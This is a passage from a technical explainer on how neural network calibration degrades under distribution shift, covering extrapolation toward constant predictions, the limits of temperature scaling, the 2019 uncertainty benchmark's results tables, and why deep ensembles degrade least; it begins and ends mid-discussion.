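Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that this fall is part of a wider pattern. As inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often move towards one fixed output, close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with NLL, that prediction is the class frequencies in the training data. The tissue network would drift towards 60% normal, 25% benign, 5% carcinoma in situ and 10% invasive carcinoma. A regression network that outputs a mean and a variance would drift towards the mean and variance of all its training answers.

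Kang's group tested this on eight datasets, with shifts such as corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new users. They trained a separate small classifier to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs, and measured the shift by how well it did so. The larger the shift, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because they kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident on those anyway.

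According to Kang's group, an unfamiliar image's features shrink as they pass through the later layers because training shapes the weights to respond to patterns in the training images, and the unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the group set the features near the end of the network to zero, the output was close to the predicted constant. In regression networks, the predicted variance rose under shift, so shift does not simply make all outputs smaller.

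Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give a formula that helps to reconcile the two findings. If $h$ is the list of features entering the last layer and $w_j$ the weights for class $j$, the score is

$$z_j = \|w_j\| \, \|h\| \cos\theta_j ,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between them. (The formula leaves out the last layer's biases, which are usually small.) The length $\|h\|$ multiplies every score, so it acts like the inverse of a temperature. Magnifying an input makes $h$ longer and the confidence higher. An image that lacks the patterns the network looks for makes $h$ shorter and the confidence lower.

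Runaway confidence is therefore the main danger when the shift enlarges a few measurements that have no upper limit, such as the nucleus diameters above. Predictions are more likely to drift towards a constant when the shift removes familiar patterns from images or text, which have many dimensions and a bounded range. Kang's theoretical analysis also uses ReLU networks but assumes inputs of length at most 1, so it doesn't conflict with a theorem about inputs that grow without limit.

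Rocha and colleagues similarly distinguish networks with few inputs and unbounded outputs from those with many inputs, a softmax, or normalization layers, which rescale the features inside a network. The softmax and normalization criteria are doubtful. A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 but does not stop one of them from approaching 1, and Kang's group saw features shrink in networks with and without normalization.

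Even for images, the outputs do not always drift towards the constant. Inputs deliberately altered to fool a network can produce longer features than normal ones, and the outputs then move away from the constant. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but when Kang's group added speckled noise, it moved away and predicted higher ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the effect of a corruption depends on whether it hides the patterns a network relies on or imitates them.

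An unfamiliar image can receive high confidence without closely resembling a training image, because a network can produce the same features from different inputs. Pearce and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect measure would score 100%, and guessing would score 50%. Networks trained from scratch averaged about 88%. The researchers attributed about 4 points of the shortfall to images that landed in high-confidence regions beyond the training data or in regions where training classes overlap, and about 7 points to unfamiliar images whose features coincided with those of training images. These figures measure ranking, and Pearce and colleagues stress that no conclusions about calibration follow from them.

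Drift towards a constant doesn't make a network calibrated. Confidence has to fall at the same rate as accuracy, and nothing in the mechanism ensures that. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers had fallen to 0.80, but this was still far above its accuracy of zero. The constant itself can also be miscalibrated. Always answering "normal" with 60% confidence is calibrated only where 60% of slides are normal.

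*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data give the same prediction for every query far enough from the data. Their accuracy on these queries is therefore the frequency of the predicted class among them.

A designer can use the drift toward a constant prediction by choosing the constant. Kang and colleagues set up a ten-class task in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and declining to answer earns 0. They trained one network to predict the points for each option. If a network can't see the image, its best prediction is −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, the trained network declined more often. An ordinary classifier could not decline, so it kept naming classes and earned fewer points as the shift grew.

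### One temperature for every shift

Temperature scaling can't correct these failures, because the engineer fits $T$ before the shift happens.

In the example with pale and dark slides, the best temperature at the first hospital is 1 because the network is already calibrated there. With two classes, the second hospital needs a temperature of about 1.55 to lower the network's confidence from 0.80 to 0.71, while the hospital with mostly pale slides needs about 0.66 to raise it from 0.80 to 0.89. These two hospitals need opposite corrections even though they have the same two kinds of slide, and data from the first hospital can't show which correction a new hospital will need.

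In the earlier example, in which accuracy fell, the $T$ of 1.36 fitted at the first hospital reduces the ECE at the second only from 0.25 to 0.21. A temperature of about 3.8 gives the lowest NLL at the second hospital, but an engineer needs labelled slides from that hospital to find it. Even this temperature leaves an ECE of about 0.08, because the two groups of predictions need different corrections.

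Temperature scaling only moves overconfidence farther from the data. In the table of nucleus diameters, $T = 2$ makes the classifier as certain at 30 micrometres as it was at 20 before scaling. A lead that grows without limit still does so when divided by a fixed number, so Hein's theorem holds at every temperature. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) also saw temperature scaling fail on satellite images with simulated cloud.

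### Two worlds with the same training data

A better method could avoid some of these failures, but no method can guarantee calibration under every shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the underlying limit in terms of accuracy. Two worlds can have the same training data but different right answers on a set of inputs that never occurs in training. A learner given only the training data must produce the same predictor in both worlds, so it is wrong on that set in at least one of them.

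The same argument applies to calibration. Suppose slides from a new scanner are the unseen set, and a network's average confidence on them is $c$. In one world all its top answers on these slides are right, and in the other they are all wrong. The signed ECE (accuracy minus confidence) is $1 - c$ in the first world and $-c$ in the second, so its magnitude is at least 0.5 in one of them. This is also true of an ensemble or a Bayesian average, because it would output the same probabilities in both worlds. Uniform probabilities don't help either, because with two classes they give $c = 0.5$, which is off by 0.5 in both worlds.

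Unlabelled data from the new setting cannot guarantee calibration without an assumption about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the training distribution and the new distribution of inputs exactly is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy. An assumption about the shift must also determine how labels relate to inputs in the new setting. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so anyone who could guarantee calibration without labels could also calculate the accuracy without them.

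Garg's group illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, and a simpler case works the same way. Suppose half the training slides show carcinoma and half benign growth. Nuclei are crowded on 90% of the carcinoma slides and 30% of the benign ones. A calibrated network that uses only crowding then answers "carcinoma" at 0.75 for crowded slides and "benign" at 0.875 for the rest. At a new clinic, only 36% of slides are crowded, compared with 60% in training. There are two possible explanations:

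| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stayed the same | How often a crowded slide shows carcinoma | How often a carcinoma slide is crowded |
| Carcinoma among all slides | 35% | 10% |
| Carcinoma among crowded slides | 75% | 25% |
| Network's average confidence | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Network's accuracy | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |

The unlabelled slides look the same in both columns. The clinic can leave the network's probabilities alone if it can assume covariate shift, but should lower the probability of carcinoma if it can assume label shift. Garg and colleagues conclude that any method that estimates accuracy correctly under one of these assumptions must estimate it incorrectly under the other.

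Covariate shift is enough in this example because the training data include both kinds of slide. When they do, weighting the training examples to match the new inputs can recover a classifier's accuracy. When they don't, an unchanged relation between input and answer may not help much. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems in which this relation stays the same and the training and new inputs are close by a standard measure, yet the learned classifier is still likely to be wrong more than half the time.

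For inputs outside the training range, the assumption must concern the form of the true function. Rocha's group note that a ReLU network trained on $f(x) = |x|$, on an interval that includes the corner at zero, continues the function almost perfectly, because the network and the function are both piecewise linear and the training data include both of the function's pieces. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth gets the other teeth wrong. Around a single corner, $|x|$ and a sawtooth can be identical, so a network trained only there would make the same predictions with the same confidence, whichever function was true.

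## What did the 2019 benchmark of uncertainty under shift find?

No method can guarantee calibration under every shift, so researchers have to measure how each method behaves under particular ones. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published what they believed was the first large comparison of this kind. Calibration worsened with shift for every method they tested, though usually least for deep ensembles. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data.

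### Tasks and methods

The benchmark has six classification tasks. Its tests include inputs from the classes the network was trained on and inputs that belong to none of those classes.

| Task | Network | Shifted inputs from known classes | Inputs from unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small convolutional network | Digits rotated by 15 to 180 degrees or moved sideways by 2 to 14 pixels | Images from Not-MNIST, a set of printed letters |
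| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 20-layer residual network | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | House numbers |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 50-layer residual network | 16 corruptions at 5 severities | None |
| Newsgroup posts on 10 topics | LSTM, a network that reads text word by word | None | Posts on 10 other topics, and unrelated sentences |
| Clicks on advertisements (Criteo) | Network with three hidden layers | Categories scrambled with a probability of 5 to 95% | None |
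| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

The researchers compared a plain softmax, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and deep ensembles of ten networks. On every task except ImageNet, they tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for each method. They chose those that gave the highest likelihood on data held out from the training set, so the tuning used no shifted data.

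### Calibration on corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues tested models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of corruption at 5 severities, which gives 80 corrupted test sets per dataset. They calculated the ECE on each set and reported the quartiles. In the table below, half of the 80 sets had an ECE above the median, and a quarter had one above the 75th percentile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
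|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

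An ECE of 0.288 is large. If all of the error is overconfidence, a network with an average confidence of 0.80 is right only 51% of the time, while an ensemble with an ECE of 0.110 and the same average confidence is right 69% of the time.

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error on both datasets, but by a smaller share when the error was large. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by 61% and the 75th percentile by 38%. On ImageNet the cuts were 29% and 21%. This would be expected from a single temperature fitted to clean images, because stronger corruption needs a stronger correction. The ensemble's cut did not shrink much at the 75th percentile on either dataset. Its 75th percentile was 62% lower than the plain network's on CIFAR-10 and 68% lower on ImageNet.

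The ensemble did not have the lowest error everywhere. At the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10, where corruption did little damage to calibration, dropout had an ECE of 0.021, temperature scaling 0.022 and the ensemble 0.031. Dropout was also slightly ahead at the median. The ensemble's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore comes mainly from the harder corruptions. An engineer who compared these methods only on clean or lightly corrupted images could easily choose temperature scaling, which costs almost nothing, and miss the difference that appears later. (The percentiles rank the 80 sets separately for each method, so two numbers in the same column may come from different corruptions.)

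Last-layer methods helped little. On CIFAR-10, last-layer dropout and last-layer variational inference both had a higher median ECE than the plain network. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout performed about as well as temperature scaling, but the median result for last-layer variational inference was about as bad as the plain network's. Drawing more samples made little difference. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process did not beat the other last-layer methods on CIFAR-10. These results are consistent with the weakness of last-layer methods described earlier, which is that unfamiliar images can have familiar features.

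### Where dropout was better calibrated but less useful

A low ECE doesn't imply useful predictions, so the Brier scores on the same corrupted sets matter too.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median Brier score | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median Brier score | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.733 | 0.914 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.726 | 0.899 |
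| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.754 | 0.922 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.604 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.728 | 0.723 | 0.896 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.732 | 0.766 | 0.938 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.667 | 0.835 |

The paper's formula gives an average over the classes, but these scores must be sums, because an average over ImageNet's 1,000 classes could not exceed 0.002. A prediction that gives every class the same probability has a summed score of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on ImageNet.

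The ensemble has the best score in every column. Dropout is second at the median on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its Brier score is worse than the plain network's, even though its median ECE there is less than half as large (0.043 against 0.102). Both networks are tested on the same images, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is the same for both. If dropout has the smaller calibration error but the worse total, its probabilities presumably separate the right class from the wrong ones less well. Its median NLL on ImageNet is also worse than the plain network's (3.046 against 2.912).

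The experimental set-up may have put dropout at a disadvantage. Each dropout network was the same size as the plain one but ran with some of its units switched off, and ImageNet was the only task without separate tuning. A peer reviewer of Ovadia and colleagues' paper asked for better-tuned dropout models. The paper's summary that dropout "consistently" beat temperature scaling and the last-layer methods is true of ECE on these two datasets, but not of the Brier score on ImageNet.

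### Variational inference on digits and beyond

The methods ranked differently on the digits. As Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved the digits further, accuracy fell by similar amounts for all the methods, but the Brier scores spread apart. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score under large shifts. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, it made fewer high-confidence predictions than any other method, and a larger share of them were correct. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score under shift than nearly every method except the plain softmax.

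(The largest rotations also change some of the right answers. A 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a network that calls it a 9 with high confidence has arguably made no mistake.)

Variational inference was less successful on larger tasks. On CIFAR-10 it needed the network changes described earlier, and even then the ensemble had lower ECE and Brier scores at the median and the 75th percentile. Variational inference still did fairly well under strong corruption, with the second-best Brier score at the 75th percentile (0.604). The researchers had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet or with LSTMs, so the benchmark has no results for it on those tasks.

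Reviewers of Ovadia and colleagues' paper asked why variational inference did best only on digits, but the paper gives no tested explanation. Variational inference is hard to train, which is probably part of the reason. Another possible reason is that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out. A small network can classify handwritten digits almost perfectly, so this assumption may be nearly correct for digits and much less so for photographs. The ranking on digits did not predict the ranking on any of the other tasks, so success on MNIST alone is little evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

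### Temperature scaling on advertising data

In the advertising task, a network estimates the probability that a user will click on an advertisement. The Criteo dataset contains 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical features and 26 categorical ones, and about a quarter of them are clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by giving each categorical value a fixed probability of being replaced with a random one. This roughly imitates how categories appear and disappear over time. The quartiles below cover the different values of that probability.

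| Method | Median Brier score | 75th percentile | Median ECE | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.385 | 0.409 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Variational inference | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.379 | 0.403 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.127 | 0.162 |
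| Deep ensemble | 0.366 | 0.395 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling made both measures worse than leaving the network unscaled. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence in every prediction, which would have reduced any overconfidence under shift, so the fitted temperature was probably below 1. In that case, the network was slightly underconfident on the held-out data, and scaling corrected this by raising its confidence, which made its probabilities less accurate under shift.

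This was the only task on which Ovadia and colleagues measured such harm. Two members of the team, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado (2020), put it more strongly in a blog post about the study, writing that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". But on corrupted photographs, it improved the ECE and the Brier score in all the columns above. The evidence indicates that temperature scaling usually helps less as the shift grows, and that it can do harm.

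The ensemble's lead was also less clear on this task. It had the best Brier score for most amounts of scrambling, but dropout did better once the probability of scrambling passed 60%. Dropout also had the best ECE, with the ensemble in the middle. Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts and found that most of the deterioration came from the reliability term. The ensemble had the best reliability over most of the range, but its resolution fell fastest. The reliability term squares each gap between forecast and frequency and ECE does not, which is one reason the two measures can rank methods differently.

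The variational network seems to have ignored its inputs. Its scores are the same at every quartile and close to those of a model that always predicts "no click" with near certainty. If users click a quarter of the time, such a model would have a Brier score of about 0.50 and an ECE of about 0.25.

A forecast that always gives the overall click rate, about 25%, has a Brier score of about 0.38. It would stay calibrated under this shift, because scrambling the categories leaves the share of clicks unchanged. At the 75th percentile, every method in the table scored worse than this constant forecast, including dropout and the ensemble. The methods could still rank advertisements better than chance, but anyone who needed the probabilities themselves would have been better off using the constant forecast.

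### Inputs from unknown classes

When an input belongs to none of the classes, every prediction is wrong, so Ovadia and colleagues measured each method's confidence and its entropy, which is how widely it spread its probabilities across the classes. They also mixed familiar and unknown inputs and measured accuracy on only the predictions above a confidence threshold. A good method gives unknown inputs low confidence, so raising the threshold removes them.

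Most networks trained on digits gave high confidence to images of letters. Among the networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on house numbers, ahead of the ensemble, while both last-layer methods did worse than the plain network. A temperature above 1 also raises the entropy on familiar images, so the high entropy on house numbers is weaker evidence for temperature scaling than it may seem.

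For text, the researchers trained networks to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, and the plain network was 95.5% accurate. They then added either posts from ten other topics, which resemble the training posts in style, or sentences from an unrelated collection. Most methods had their highest entropy on the unrelated sentences. Only the ensemble also had consistently higher entropy on the posts from other topics, and it had the best accuracy at a given confidence. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on those posts, and the last-layer methods again gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network.

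The bacterial genomes come closest to a problem a laboratory would face. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built the task because biologists keep discovering new bacteria. They cite estimates that 60 to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria. Many of the sequences given to a classifier trained on known bacteria will therefore belong to none of its classes, and a confident wrong answer could mislead a diagnosis.

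Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, with an accuracy of about 0.8 on new sequences from those classes. They then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. The ensemble did best, followed by dropout and then temperature scaling. Even so, fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right, compared with at least 90% for a calibrated model. If half of the sequences came from unknown classes, as in Ren and colleagues' tests, accuracy across all predictions would have been about 40%. Keeping only the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more would then have removed many of the unknown sequences, but far too many would have remained for that confidence to be justified.

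### Is the ensemble better only because it is bigger?

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, and a reviewer of the paper by Ovadia and colleagues asked whether this alone explained the ensemble's results. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in a convolutional layer) in the plain and dropout networks. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

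Doubling the filters in every layer gives the control about four times as many weights, which is fewer than an ensemble of ten has but nearly as many as an ensemble of five, and five members were enough for most of the improvement. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found some further gain, with diminishing returns beyond five. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet under increasing blur. Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference also showed diminishing returns beyond about five samples.

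Size is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the ensemble's lead, at least for this kind of network. The experiments did not identify the actual reason, which later studies investigated.

### Limits of the evidence

All the shifts that kept the true answer among the network's classes were artificial. The researchers rotated digits, corrupted photographs with software and randomized categorical features. Some of these shifts imitate real conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose Gaussian noise because it appears in low light, and frost because ice crystals form on lenses. But a real change of hospital or camera can alter many things at once, including how often each class occurs, and the benchmark didn't test such a change.

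The quartiles also count every corruption and severity equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but nobody has measured those frequencies here. The 75th percentile of 0.053 for ensembles on ImageNet means that about a quarter of the chosen test sets had a larger error. It does not estimate how often the error would be larger on images from a camera in use.

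The ECE figures are unsigned, so they alone can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The other measurements suggest that overconfidence was the main problem under strong shift, and Snoek and Nado describe the models as becoming "confidently wrong". Under mild shift, it is less clear whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. This matters for a method like ensembling, which lowers confidence whenever the members disagree.

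Ovadia and colleagues also left out methods that model the inputs themselves or use a separate detector for unfamiliar data, because these rest on different assumptions and are hard to compare fairly. Such methods can fail too. When Ren and colleagues trained a network to estimate how probable a DNA sequence was, its estimates barely distinguished known bacteria from unknown ones, scoring 0.626 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The estimates depended heavily on a sequence's proportion of the bases G and C, which can be similar in unrelated bacteria. Ren and colleagues got better results by comparing each estimate with that of a second network, trained on randomly mutated sequences, which largely cancelled out this background pattern.

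On some tasks the networks were small even for 2019 (the text classifier had a single layer of 32 units), and the researchers trained them only on the data for each task. The benchmark has no regression tasks, so it gives no evidence about how often prediction intervals contain the true value. It also predates the widespread use of large pretrained models, whose errors under shift may not follow the same pattern. A later collection of benchmarks, *Uncertainty Baselines* (2021), added wider image networks, the pretrained language model BERT and tasks such as detecting eye disease in diabetic patients.

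## Why do deep ensembles degrade least, and when do they fail?

There are two main explanations for the ensemble's lead in the 2019 benchmark. One is that networks trained from different random starts learn different functions, which agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The other is that an ensemble is a better predictor than its members, so a single network that predicted equally well would be equally robust to shift. Both have experimental support, and they conflict less than they seem to because different experiments compared ensembles with different alternatives.

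### Different starts, different solutions

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested whether separate training runs learn different functions. It trained image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and measured how often two networks predicted different classes for the same test image. Checkpoints from a single run mostly gave the same predictions. When networks started from different random weights, their predictions differed far more often, although they were about equally accurate. Shuffling the training data differently added some variety, but the starting weights mattered more.

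Fort and colleagues then tried to get the same variety from one trained network. They sampled weights around its final weights in four ways: dropout, two kinds of normal distribution fitted to weights from late in training, and steps in random directions. Some samples were far from the original weights, but their predictions stayed similar. At the same accuracy, predictions differed more between independently trained networks than between the sampled ones, and the gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

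This matters under shift because the average of several near-copies of an overconfident prediction is still overconfident. On CIFAR-10-C, independent runs had the highest disagreement (the last term in the entropy formula), and the gap between them and the sampled networks grew as the corruption became more severe. On house numbers, the disagreement was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.155 for networks sampled by taking steps in random directions, and 0.034 for networks sampled from the simpler normal distribution.

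Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accept the explanation that Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference trail deep ensembles because both explore the area around one solution. The evidence about variational inference is indirect, though. Fort and colleagues approximated it with normal distributions fitted to an ordinary training run instead of training variational networks like those in the 2019 benchmark. Their experiments also can't show that diversity is necessary, because they included no individual network that predicts as well as the ensemble.

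### A single network that predicts as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, made that comparison. They agree that members disagree more on shifted data, but they asked whether the disagreement adds anything to what the members' own uncertainty already shows. They measured uncertainty with $U(p) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

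$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} U(p_s)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{K} (p_{s,j} - \bar p_j)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

For the three members that gave probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 to class A, the average member uncertainty is 0.152 and the disagreement is 0.303, which add up to 0.455.

Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree about as much on shifted images as on ordinary ones when the members are equally unsure about both. Any difference was a few percentage points at most or was not statistically significant. They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks. The shifted images were corrupted copies and newly collected photographs of the same classes. This suggests that disagreement rises under shift because more images leave the individual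 members unsure, not because disagreement is a separate sign of unfamiliarity. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in treating disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Disagreement does improve the ensemble's Brier score, which, when summed over classes, equals the members' average score minus the disagreement. In the example above, the ensemble scores 0.303 better than its average member, whichever class is right. To test whether a larger network would bring the same gain, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. The two also improved on much the same images. Their gains over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and about 0.77 on the newer one, roughly what two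 equally good ensembles would have shown.

A broader test covered 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Among these networks, performance on ordinary data largely predicted performance on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same trend for error rate, NLL, the Brier score and a calibration measure that squares each gap between confidence and accuracy. They therefore did no better on shifted data than a single network with the same performance on ordinary data would be expected to do.

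Ovadia and colleagues found that wider CIFAR-10 networks did no better than the originals under medium and strong corruption. This doesn't necessarily contradict Abe and colleagues' claim, which covers only networks that already match an ensemble on ordinary data. Widening is only one way of trying to build such a network. The two results would conflict only if the wider networks had matched the ensemble on clean images and then fallen behind on corrupted ones.

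Abe and colleagues also could not test the ensemble's 2019 lead on ECE, the measure on which that lead was largest. Across single networks, they found little correlation between ECE on ordinary data and ECE on shifted data, so they had no trend to compare ensembles with.

The two explanations are compatible because they compare the ensemble with different alternatives. The diversity of independent runs is a good reason to choose an ensemble over dropout or variational inference when the architecture is fixed. But Abe and colleagues' results give no reason to prefer an ensemble if the engineer can train a better single network instead. They add that such a network is not always easy to find, whereas ensembling reliably improves an existing one.

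### Averaging lowers confidence

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, point out that averaging the members' predictions makes them less confident, which improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. They trained 30 networks on a small training set from each of three image datasets and averaged their predictions. The networks were overconfident on CIFAR-100, nearly calibrated on Imagewoof (photographs of dog breeds) and underconfident on CIFAR-10. Averaging lowered confidence on all three, so it improved calibration on CIFAR-100 and worsened it on the other two.

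Signed ECE is accuracy minus average confidence, so if averaging raises accuracy by 2 points and lowers confidence by 5 points, signed ECE rises by 0.07. Overconfident members at −0.10 then become an ensemble at −0.03, which is a large improvement, but members at +0.01 become an underconfident ensemble at +0.08.

Shift usually makes networks overconfident, so lower confidence is usually a step in the right direction. This may also be why the ensemble's ECE in the 2019 benchmark was worse than dropout's on the mildest CIFAR-10 corruptions but better on the harder ones. (Some training methods produce underconfident networks to begin with, and certain kinds of data augmentation are among them.)

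An ensemble's confidence falls further when its members disagree more, but the amount of disagreement need not match how overconfident the members are. Rahaman and Thiery observed the resulting overconfidence without artificially corrupting any images. They trained ensembles on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the ordinary test images by their distance from the nearest training image, using features from a separately trained network. The ensembles spread their probabilities more widely on distant images, but accuracy fell faster than confidence, so they became more overconfident with distance.

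To correct underconfident ensembles, they average the members' predictions and then fit one temperature to the result. Calibrating each member first works less well because averaging lowers confidence again. Averaging first roughly halved the ECE on several benchmarks with little training data. Under shift, however, this temperature has the same weakness as any other temperature fitted to in-distribution data.

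### How much error remains

Deep ensembles can degrade badly even when they degrade least. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the 2019 benchmark with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, using four ensemble members, four dropout passes and the highest severity of corruption. BatchEnsemble is a kind of ensemble whose members share most of their weights to save computing resources.

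| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, clean | Disagreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.941 | 0.558 | 0.034 | 0.323 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 | 0.578 | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 0.575 | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

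The deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 29 times as large on corrupted ones. Its ECE was 79% lower than the single network's on clean images and only 36% lower on corrupted ones.

If all the calibration error on corrupted images was overconfidence, average confidence there was 0.88 for the single network and 0.78 for the ensemble. The ensemble's lower ECE then came almost entirely from this 10-point difference in confidence, with less than 2 points from better accuracy, which fits Rahaman and Thiery's account. The ensemble's confidence still fell much too little between clean and corrupted images, by only about 17 points while its accuracy fell by 38.

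Dropout was about as accurate as the ensemble on the corrupted images but had a clearly higher ECE. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for equal calibration. (Zamyatin and colleagues switched dropout on only after training, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

An ensemble's uncertainty can even fall under shift, when it should rise. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, studied ensembles of ten small networks on tabular data. To create a shift, they picked the two most influential numerical features in each dataset and moved every case with an extreme value of either from the training data to the test set. If the two features are independent, these cases make up about half of the test set, and the rest are ordinary. The table gives the deep ensemble's total entropy and the part due to disagreement.

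| Task | Total, ordinary | Total, shifted | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 0.291 | 0.253 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Breast cancer | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Nasal or oral vowel (Phoneme) | 0.323 | 0.351 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

On the income and cancer data, total uncertainty fell under shift. Disagreement rose slightly, but the members' own entropy fell by more. The drop may have been appropriate, because extreme values can make a case easier to classify, and Blørstad and colleagues describe predictive performance as unchanged. But anyone using total uncertainty to detect shift would have concluded that the data had become more familiar.

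Ensemble disagreement can also overstate the error, as it did under shift on Californian house prices, which the researchers had scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ensemble's typical error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, while its average variance rose from 0.011 to 0.417. The latter corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.65, more than three times the typical error, though a few extreme cases may dominate that average.

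### Why the members share their errors

Averaging can only remove errors that differ between ensemble members, and few did on Zamyatin and colleagues' corrupted images. If four networks were each right 55.8% of the time, erred independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other nine classes, a simple vote among them would be right about 78% of the time. The actual ensemble was right 57.5% of the time.

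Fort and colleagues calculated a similar benchmark for pairs of networks. If two networks have accuracies $a$ and $b$ on $C$ classes and their errors are independent, they give different answers to a share

$$d = a(1-b) + b(1-a) + (1-a)(1-b)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

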